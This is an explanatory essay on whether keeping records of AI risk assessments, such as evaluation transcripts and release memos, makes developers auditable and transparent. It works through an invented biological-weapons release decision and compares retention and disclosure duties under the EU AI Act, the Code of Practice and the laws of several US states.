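# Keeping records of AI risk assessments for audit, and whether it increases transparency

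## What it means to keep an AI risk assessment open to audit

In an AI risk assessment, assessors identify what harm an AI system could do, judge how likely and how severe that harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Keeping an assessment open to audit means storing the evidence and reasoning behind it so that someone who had no part in the work can check it later. Accountants and government departments have long worked this way. Laws and technical standards now call for the same practice in organisations that build or use AI, in the hope that outsiders can find out how these organisations handle risk. Critics expect this to produce mere paperwork or to discourage staff from writing down their concerns.

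### A release decision, two years later

Before releasing a new general-purpose model, a developer might want to know whether it could give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. Its staff run model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They ask the model written questions about virology, give it faulty laboratory protocols to correct, and have specialists try to extract useful advice in long sessions. The results fall below the company's threshold, the level of ability above which it would hold the model back or add safeguards. The company releases the model with a system card (also called a model card), which summarises the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Two years later, an outsider asks whether the decision to release it was sound.

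The case is invented, but companies make this kind of decision with every major release. In its published summary for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. A reader learns what harm the company considered, where it drew the line, which side the model fell on and, very roughly, how sure the company was.

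Full system cards go further but still have gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the documents for three leading models of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a checklist of what a reader needs to interpret a chemical or biological test. All three documents were among the most detailed of their time, and each had useful details that the others lacked. None included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation (the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance), or a concrete description of what result would have overturned the company's conclusion.

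Missing context of this sort can change what a score means. OpenAI's o3 did no better than an older model, o1, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments when OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 did clearly better. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, but a reader of the system card could still easily have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

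SecureBio found this out without OpenAI's files. Retesting can replace record-keeping for some questions, as long as the model is still available and the version on sale behaves like the version the company tested. Neither is certain after two years. A retest also can't show whether the company fixed its threshold before or after it saw the scores, whether a team ran another test and left out the bad result, or whether a biologist on the staff objected and what answer she got. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. To learn these things, an outsider needs the company's messages, minutes and test transcripts, which are full records of each test run, with the input,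 the model's output and any tool use.

"Sound" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model turned out to be harmless, and what happened after release may be better evidence of that than anything in the company's archive. It can also mean that releasing the model was reasonable given what the company knew at the time. The outcome doesn't settle this second question, because it also depends on luck, so the outsider needs to know how people reached the decision. English courts do much the same when they review the decisions of public bodies. They generally examine whether the process was right rather than whether the outcome was. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take that practice as their model for algorithmic systems and call a system "reviewable" when its operators keep the records that such a review would need.

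### Records, audits and transparency

People who argue about this subject use its main words loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

A record is any stored item that shows how someone carried out an assessment or reached its conclusions. It can be a formal report or a chat message in which an engineer mentions that half the test runs crashed. Retention means keeping a record complete and findable for a set period. A transcript on a former employee's laptop may still exist, but the company has not retained it in any useful sense.

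An audit is a check by someone independent of the work, who applies stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A safety team that rereads its own results has not conducted an audit, and neither has a visiting expert who only offers impressions. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) give a similar definition. They apply it to a company's internal audit team as well as to outside firms, but note that outsiders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" only for audits by third parties with deep access to non-public information. The outsider in the biological weapons case would still have to examine an internal audit, just as they would any other record.

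An assessment is auditable if an independent person could check it from the surviving evidence and the access on offer, whether or not anyone has done so. Transparency is the extent to which people outside the organisation can learn what it did and why, and the term means little unless one specifies which people. Verma and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two, and an assessment can have either without the other. A company could open every file to one government inspector and publish nothing, which would make its assessment auditable but tell the public almost nothing about it. Another company could publish a hundred pages of scores but delete the transcripts, so the public would have plenty of figures that no one could verify.

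*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides records into those *from* an algorithmic system and those *about* it. Records from the system are logs of its inputs, outputs and actions. Records about the system cover how people commissioned, built, tested and supervised it, and include risk assessments, specifications, notes and training manuals. In the biological weapons case, a transcript of the model answering a virology question is a record from the system, while the memo explaining why the company chose its threshold is a record about it.

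The outsider needs the transcripts to regrade every answer rather than take the score on trust, and the memo to learn why the company thought the score acceptable.

Logs are also easier to collect than reasons. Software can store logs automatically, but a person has to write a reason down, usually while busy with other work. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people responsible for a system do not think to record its organisational side, perhaps because they do not realise that anyone will need it. An outsider who arrives two years later may then find an excellent archive of model outputs but no record of the decision, even though no one concealed anything.

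### Who owes an account to whom

Much of the writing on records and AI starts from the theory of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government. Bovens defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, because people were using the word for anything good about an institution. Under his definition, the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

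The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, can usually expose waste but have to leave it to parliament to act. But Bovens argues that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise an organisation is only providing information, on whatever terms it likes.

On this definition a system card is not yet an account, because it is addressed to everyone and no particular reader has the standing to ask a follow-up question and expect a reply. Bovens argues more generally that open information is an important precondition of accountability but does not by itself lead to scrutiny by a specific forum. If the outsider in the case is a regulator who can demand the transcripts and penalise the company, the company is accountable to that regulator. It is probably not accountable to a graduate student who can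 only ask for them by email, however good its archive is. Some cases fall in between, because Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, as when a company volunteers for an audit.

A court deciding who is liable for an injury, a regulator checking compliance and a scientist who doubts the test design would each ask for different records. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever receives it. This standard is a reason not to store everything, but it is hard to meet because the company must guess who will ask for its records in two years.

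One criticism of the two-party picture is that it leaves out the people who get hurt. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on the documents that algorithmic assessments produce, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022)

 adds the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. The addition matters for biological risk. Those who would bear the harm from a bad release decision are more or less everybody, and almost none of them will ever read a transcript. They depend on some forum reading it for them and then telling them what it found.

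### Kept, shown, published

An organisation can keep a record internal, show it to a named outsider (usually under a confidentiality agreement), or publish it. People often confuse these options. When a company promises to "document" its assessments, its audience may hear a promise to publish them. A critic may call a test secret when a government institute has already read the results. Reed and colleagues note that several developers give national AI safety institutes details of their evaluations.

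*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, shows how much the difference can matter. Anthropic had published a report arguing that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied heavily on an internal survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to the published report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

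It was already public that five of the 16 had at first given answers that pointed the other way, and that Anthropic had gone back to them. METR learned only through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. The mistake did not change METR's view that the risk was also very low, which rested largely on evidence from outside the report.

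The public had one sentence about the survey. METR had the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Any fuller record stayed inside Anthropic. METR's access also didn't guarantee that anyone else would hear of the error, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing from the text.

Some details may be unsafe to publish, since a full account of how a model helped with work on a pathogen could help someone else do that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that, because of such concerns, developers report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them. The usual compromise is redaction, which means removing passages from a document before others see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators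 should get an auditor's full report, and everyone else a redacted or summarised one. The public would then learn the auditor's conclusion but have to trust the auditor about whatever was left out.

### From keeping to transparency

Keeping a record leads to transparency only if a series of other things also happens. In the biological weapons case, they would be as follows.

1. Someone makes the record. If the decision to release took place in a corridor, there is nothing to retain.
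2. The record is truthful. The memo gives the company's actual reasons, and the test log includes the runs that went badly.
3. It survives for two years, unaltered, somewhere a person can find it.
4. It reaches an outsider, who also needs some way of knowing that it is not a selection. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem": confirming that the company has left out nothing material.
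5. The outsider understands it. Too much material can defeat a reader as thoroughly as too little, whether the company intends that or not.
6. The outsider reports what the record shows, or acts on it.

If each of these six links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold only a little more than half the time. That figure is illustrative, and the links are surely not independent. For example, a company that expects a capable auditor may write better memos, but it may also write more guarded ones, in which case strengthening the fourth link has weakened the second.

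Records can do some good even when outsiders learn nothing from them. Bovens points out that accountability works partly through anticipation, and a manager who has to write down a reason for accepting a risk may notice that the reason is poor. That would improve safety without making the assessment more transparent to anyone outside.

Supporters and critics agree that a record must exist before anyone can check it. They disagree about how often records written with an auditor in mind are truthful, how often outsiders with the skill to read them get access, and how often that access leads to any action.

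## What laws and standards require to be kept, for how long, and who may see it

Where no law applies, a company decides which records of a risk assessment to make, how long to keep them and who may see them. The European Union and several American states have begun to regulate some of these choices. Their rules cover reports and summaries much better than they cover the test transcripts and internal messages that the outsider in the biological weapons case would need.

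### Which rules apply, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets separate documentation duties for AI systems and for the general-purpose models they are built on. Among systems, the duties are heaviest for those the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applicants or scoring borrowers, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

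The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor could therefore start selling a hiring tool to private employers before 2 December 2027 and never have to produce the documentation, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still writing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

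The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Two of its chapters concern records. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers general-purpose models generally, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers those with systemic risk. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act. Only official standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

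In the United States, the comparable laws come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. In March 2026, New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the whole text of the state's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, though the Illinois audit requirement starts a year later. All three laws cover frontier developers, whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations, and reserve most duties for "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. Some of these laws may not survive federal opposition. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, names the New York and California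 laws as prime targets for a federal campaign against state regulation of AI.

Companies not covered by these laws may still follow ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to keep the documented results of its AI risk assessments, but does not specify for how long. A company can pay a certification body to check that it follows the standard.

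The table compares the main duties. "Raw test evidence" means transcripts and logs of individual test runs, not reports about them. "Deployment" means the period when a model is available to outside users.

| Rule | Records to keep | Minimum period | Who may see them | Raw test evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems: technical documentation | Design, risk management and testing documents | 10 years from market placement | National authorities, and certification bodies where the Act involves them | Yes, test logs |
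| AI Act, high-risk systems: operating logs | Automatic logs of events during use | 6 months | Provider or deployer; authorities on request | No |
| EU Code: model documentation | Descriptions of evaluations, results and safeguards | 10 years from market placement | AI Office on request | Samples only, in a separate report |
| EU Code: key decisions | Processes, decisions and justifications | None stated | AI Office on request | No |
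| EU Code: serious incidents | Causes, harm and response | 5 years from the incident or its documentation, whichever is later | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Inputs and outputs that led to the incident |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (2026 text) | Unredacted versions of redacted passages | 5 years | No right of inspection stated | No |
| New York RAISE Act (2025 text, since replaced) | Unredacted safety protocol; details of tests and results | Deployment plus 5 years | State officials, for the protocol | Enough detail to repeat the tests |
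| Illinois: audit report | Unredacted report | Deployment plus 5 years | State and public, with redactions | No |
| Illinois: published documents | Unredacted versions of redacted passages | 5 years | The auditor | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Results of risk assessments | Left to the organisation | Certification auditor | Not specified |

### Test evidence

On paper, European law asks for more evidence about the testing of a hiring tool than about the testing of a frontier model.

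Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops the system and puts its name on it) must prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Article 11, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* reproduces, requires this documentation to give the authorities the information they need to assess compliance. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include a description of the risk management system and the metrics the provider used, as well as test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The Act's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for 10 years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must decide what happens to the documentation if the provider goes bankrupt during that period. The New York and Illinois laws have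 no rule for bankruptcy, although the failure of a start-up is one of the more likely ways for records to be lost.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how a system functioned. These logs help to explain what a system did to someone, but contain little about the assessment that came before its release. Taylor Wessing's *obligations on providers*, a law firm's summary, says providers must keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. If an employer's hiring tool rejects an applicant and she first consults a lawyer eight months later, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless some other law required it to be kept. The provider could still have to keep its test reports for another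 nine years.

Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety & Security Chapter sets the 10-year rule for frontier models. Signatories commit to keeping detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, their safety mitigations and their model evaluations, "including their results and strategies". Because the commitment is to keep a description, a developer could probably meet it with a careful report even after deleting the records of every test run behind it, though one could argue that a transcript is part of a result.

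Under Measure 7.3, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models) before releasing a model. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, and explain how testers scored each evaluation and elicited the model's best performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcripts that materially help in understanding a risk.

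Five samples show a reader what the test looked like, which Reed and colleagues could not learn from the public documents they compared. But five samples are too few to check a score. If a software fault spoiled one test run in ten and made the model look less capable than it was, the chance that five random samples would all miss the fault is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one spoiled run.

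The Office can ask for more samples, and signatories have agreed to supply "a sufficiently large number" of them. The Code does not specify how long a developer must keep the remaining transcripts, so this power is probably most useful in the first months after release, before developers may have deleted them.

### The reasons for a decision

The outsider in the biological weapons case also wanted the memo explaining why the company chose its threshold. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the Model Report to give a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, including the safety margins, and to set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office should therefore be receiving an account of what would overturn a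 company's conclusion, which Reed and colleagues could not find in public documents.

But a Model Report is an account that a company writes for its regulator, and the evidence behind the report is less protected. Signatories agree to "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. The 10-year period appears in the text before this commitment and, on the most natural reading, does not apply to it. No other retention period applies to it either.

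Signatories also need not collect this material in one place until the Office asks for it. This sensibly spares companies from maintaining a second archive that may never be used, but it also means that a company may assemble the evidence for a decision only after it learns that the regulator has doubts. Late compilation does little harm if the original messages and minutes still exist. Otherwise, the Office will get a reconstruction by people who already know how the decision turned out.

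The Code requires companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, but it sets no fixed period for records of "key decisions". It states in a recital that the information leading up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, so companies must document relevant information beforehand. The same concern seems to apply to the reasons for a release decision, which people also forget and reword.

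American state laws require less explanation of a developer's reasons. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The New York and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon, so these laws cover the invented case, but none of them requires the company to keep the memo.

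### The duty that New York dropped

For a few months, New York law included a rule for keeping records of AI tests. The New York State Senate's 2025 text required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep this information for as long as the model stayed deployed, plus five years.

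Even this rule applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and a person can repeat a procedure without seeing the transcripts of the first attempt. But while the model remained available, an outsider with the prompts, tools, scoring rules and original results could have rerun the test on it and compared scores.

The New York State Senate's 2026 text repealed the article that contained this duty and added no equivalent. The remaining rule concerns redaction. A developer may remove passages from the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 and the Illinois Act contain the same rule.

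A redaction rule requires a company to keep only the text it removed from a document before publishing it. If a developer drafts a 60-page account of its biological tests and blacks out 20 pages, it has to keep those 20 pages. Another developer that publishes a two-page summary with nothing blacked out has nothing to keep under the rule. If anything, this rewards companies for writing less, though they may also feel pressure to write more because customers and researchers can see how little a two-page summary contains.

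New York also removed a right of inspection. The 2025 text let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The 2026 text has no equivalent provision, although the attorney general could presumably demand documents during a lawsuit.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes to the 2025 bill. DWT quotes her objection that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The replication duty is a fair example, because two competent engineers could easily disagree about how much detail is enough. The new text also brought New York's law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical,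 so a developer can write each document once.

Some of the changes give outsiders more information. The 2026 text requires developers to publish a summary of what they found when they tested a particular model. The 2025 text required them to publish their safety protocol but not this summary. The 2026 text also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A new office within the Department of Financial Services may write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use these powers to restore part of the old duty, though it is not required to.

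### An auditor in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest towards letting an outsider see unpublished evidence. A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

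The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, expressly including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. What is necessary depends on what the audit has to establish. The section under audit requires a developer to comply with its own framework and forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can hardly judge whether "the model fell below our threshold" is misleading without looking at the tests, so there is a good argument that the auditor may ask for test transcripts. A company could respond that its summary tables are enough, and the Act does not settle the matter.

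Under the Illinois Act, a company may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read everything on its premises and by restricting "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". Some of this is reasonable for an archive that could include instructions for handling a pathogen. But it makes the auditor's work hard to check afterwards, because the auditor might leave with no papers. Financial auditors, by contrast, have to keep their working papers for years.

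The scheme is weaker on retention. The company must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It has no express duty to keep the evidence the auditor examined, or to keep any evidence before the audit. Yearly audits still give the company a practical reason to keep its test logs until the auditor arrives, but it has less reason to keep them afterwards.

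Someone reading the report years later should at least be able to tell what kind of audit it was. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so an auditor who saw only summary tables would have to disclose that. It must also describe any material deviations from the Act, with the company's explanation for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must list the personnel and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

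Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either office may ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it on the usual grounds. The Act exempts "any unredacted version" held by the state from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently thought that officials might obtain one.

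New York may follow Illinois in requiring third-party audits. Its RAISE Act left out the audits that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but in May 2026 the act's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a separate bill to add them. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, which tracks the bill, lists it as still in committee. The bill would go beyond Illinois in a few respects. State officials could inspect the unredacted report on request. The verifier would have to check whether the company's redactions were justified and whether its public statements conflicted with the findings, and would publish the summary itself. From 2029, companies could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The developer would have to keep the report for at least five years but, as in Illinois, not the underlying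 tests.

### What regulators and the public see

In Europe the regulator receives far more than the public does. The AI Office gets each Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, the company must generally send an update every six months, with a log of what changed and why. Because the Office has its own copy, a report can survive even if the company loses it.

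The public gets a summarised version of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Under the Transparency Chapter, businesses that build on a model can request documentation about its capabilities and limits, and the developer should answer within 14 days.

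The American laws, by contrast, require a large developer to publish its summaries with every new frontier model, either separately or in a system card. Illinois also requires them in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The public therefore has a firmer right to a summary in Illinois than in the EU, although EU officials can expect to see much more than Illinois officials can.

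Developers give some material to American officials in confidence. Large developers send New York and Illinois a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to these states within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York and Illinois exempt both the summaries and the incident reports from freedom of information requests. Each year, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, the states will publish, or at least send to their legislatures, anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. This information may help legislators see a trend, but no one could use it to check a particular company's assessment.

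### False statements and missing penalties

All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

This ban could do more for record-keeping than some of the retention rules. To show that a public statement was misleading, an attorney general needs evidence of what the company knew when it made the statement. A company needs the same evidence to show good faith, so it is in an honest developer's interest to keep its test results and minutes, though a developer with something to hide has a reason not to keep them. The ban's effect would also depend heavily on how courts interpret "materially". A court might well treat an error like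 the one METR found in Anthropic's account of its staff survey as immaterial.

New York's 2025 wording prohibited omissions as well as false statements, but only if the developer made them knowingly. The current text drops the requirement of knowledge, which makes it stricter on careless companies, but it no longer mentions omissions. If a company left a bad result out of a summary, the state would have to argue that the omission made the summary misleading.

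New York and Illinois both allow penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the listed grounds for these penalties are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Illinois also lists failing to have an audit. Neither law lists failing to keep a record. The 2025 New York text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first breach of any duty in its main section, including the duty to keep records.

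If a company promises in its published framework to store test transcripts for seven years, deleting them after two would break the framework. Both states can penalise that.

### One model, several clocks

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases a model in the EU and Illinois on 1 March 2028. It documents a serious incident on 1 June 2030, the day it occurs, and withdraws the model everywhere on 1 March 2031. The earliest dates it could discard its records would be roughly as follows.

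- **1 March 2033:** passages that it redacted from the transparency report at release. Illinois requires five years without naming a starting point, and this assumes the date of publication.
- **1 June 2035:** records of the incident, under Measure 9.4 of the Code. If the company had added a document a month later, that document would have to stay a month longer.
- **1 March 2036:** the unredacted Illinois audit reports, five years after withdrawal.
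- **1 March 2038:** the descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards under Measure 10.1 of the Code, ten years after release.

The European retention period starts when a model is released, and the Illinois period starts when it is withdrawn. If a model is deployed for more than five years, the Illinois period ends later. Frontier models have tended to be withdrawn sooner than that, but a model built into hospital or factory software might stay in use longer.

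The Illinois date also assumes a lenient reading of the Act. The company must keep the report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, but the Act does not specify which model. An audit covers the whole company, and a successful developer always has some frontier model deployed. On a literal reading, the five years might not begin until the company stops deploying frontier models altogether. A cautious records manager would keep every audit report indefinitely, since storing a document this small costs almost nothing.

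Transcripts are far bulkier, and none of the listed dates applies to them. If New York's 2025 text had survived and the developer also offered the model there, it would have had to keep enough detail to repeat the tests until 1 March 2036. Now the developer could delete most of its transcripts soon after sending the AI Office five samples from each evaluation, and would have a problem only if the Office or an Illinois auditor later asked for the rest.

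## The case that keeping records increases transparency

A developer that may lawfully delete most of its transcripts soon after release will want a reason to keep them. People who want companies to keep more records first point out that outsiders currently know little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems and how well safeguards work.

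Frameworks for reducing AI risk often recommend documentation. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed frameworks and found documentation of systems in ten of the frameworks. They classed it under transparency and accountability, but did not evaluate whether any of the measures work, so the case for records has to rest on argument and a few historical examples. Supporters make five main arguments, which are easier to judge separately because only some of them concern what outsiders learn.

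### Reviewability and traceability

Much research on opaque algorithms tries to explain the model's outputs. Cobbe and colleagues think this misses a lot of what a court or regulator would want to know, because problems often start outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or the assumptions its designers made. They base their idea of reviewability on the English courts, which can check whether an official considered the relevant facts, ignored the irrelevant ones and made the decision herself, without knowing everything she was thinking. Similarly, a reviewer can examine which data the engineers selected and how staff used the results without understanding the model's inner workings.

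Cobbe and colleagues' framework covers a system from commissioning through model building and use to any later investigation. Wherever someone makes a choice, they say, the organisation should consider what record would let another person review it. For a risk assessment, they suggest keeping the assessment and its outcome, any safeguards that followed from it, who carried it out and whether that person took advice. For model building, they also suggest recording the options that people dismissed. The equivalent in the biological weapons case would be a threshold that the company considered and rejected.

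They also insist on recording what happens when people use a system, since practice often departs from the written procedure. The same applies to testing, where a plan for three-hour sessions with virologists is not evidence that any session lasted three hours.

The related idea of traceability concerns how records connect. Kroll (2021) argues in *Outlining Traceability* that one should be able to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behavior. An outsider should be able to start from the words "below our threshold" in a system card and work back to the score, the transcripts behind it and the memo that set the threshold. A company might keep all of these records and still fail this test if, for instance, it ran the evaluation three times and nobody noted which run produced the published number.

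### Evidence that disappears

The simplest argument for keeping records is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. The European Commission's Code of Practice gives this as its reason for having companies document information before a serious incident. A company can always delete a transcript later, but it can't undo the deletion.

Suppose that in the biological weapons case, police find the model's advice on a suspect's computer 18 months after the model's release. The advice concerns a laboratory technique that the company's testers briefly explored and then set aside. Nobody had any reason to look for the transcripts of those tests before then. If the transcripts still exist, an outsider can see whether the testers got useful advice out of the model and what they did about it. The company could perhaps rerun the test if it has kept the model, but it couldn't recreate the conversation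 in which somebody decided the technique wasn't worth pursuing.

NIST's *Govern*, part of a guide to the US standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, says that proper storage lets staff quickly retrieve critical information when something goes wrong. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), recommends keeping records while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterwards. It doesn't specify how many years, but in comments to NTIA, the law firm DLA Piper suggested three and a group of music industry bodies suggested at least seven.

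None of this justifies keeping everything, which Cobbe and colleagues warn is often impractical and puts people's privacy at risk.

This argument concerns whether records survive. It is hard to dispute, but it shows only that transparency remains possible, because outsiders learn nothing from records, even complete ones, that they can't access.

### An account with a date on it

People tend to describe a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Some do so dishonestly, but people can also easily misremember the threshold they ended up using as the one they started with.

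Imagine that in March the company writes a memo saying that a score of 60% on a virology test would put the model above its threshold. In May the model scores 63%. The staff conclude that the test is too easy and raise the cutoff to 75%, and in June the system card reports that the model is below the company's threshold. That statement is true, and raising the cutoff may have been right, since tests do turn out to be too easy. But someone would need to read the March memo to learn that the staff raised the cutoff after the score came in, because the system card doesn't mention it.

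The Code requires something like this for safety frameworks. Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must add a version number, the date, and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. If a company forecast 2029 and reached that level in 2027, the recorded forecast would contradict any later claim that it had expected this.

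*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the oil industry among its lessons for AI. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change. Six months earlier John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford, had told the industry's own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". If the notes of that briefing had been undated, the institute could have said that it learned of the danger after the booklet came out.

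A dated record helps an outsider detect, though not prevent, later changes to a company's account, provided that the record arrives unaltered and the outsider has grounds to trust the date. The AI Office receives each version of a framework at the time, so it can already compare them, which increases transparency at least for the regulator. An internal memo increases transparency only once someone outside the company reads it.

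### Reasons on paper

Having to write down the reason for a decision may improve it. NTIA argues that documentation makes the people who build AI systems "more reflective about impacts", such as discriminatory outputs. NIST suggests that even adding their contact details to a document can give people a stronger sense of ownership of the work.

Cobbe and colleagues discuss a case that shows how keeping records could increase transparency. Critics said an American model for predicting reoffending was racially biased because, of the people who committed no further crimes, it had rated black defendants medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white defendants. The developers replied that the model was fair because, among defendants with the same score, roughly the same share of black and white people reoffended. Both definitions of fairness are reasonable, but in practice a model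 can't satisfy both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that developers should record how they define and measure objectives like fairness, so that others can debate those decisions. Having to write this down also makes developers more likely to notice that they are choosing between definitions.

Similarly, to explain why a score is acceptable in the biological weapons case, the memo's author has to state what score would have been unacceptable. She might then discover that her colleagues had never agreed on where that limit was.

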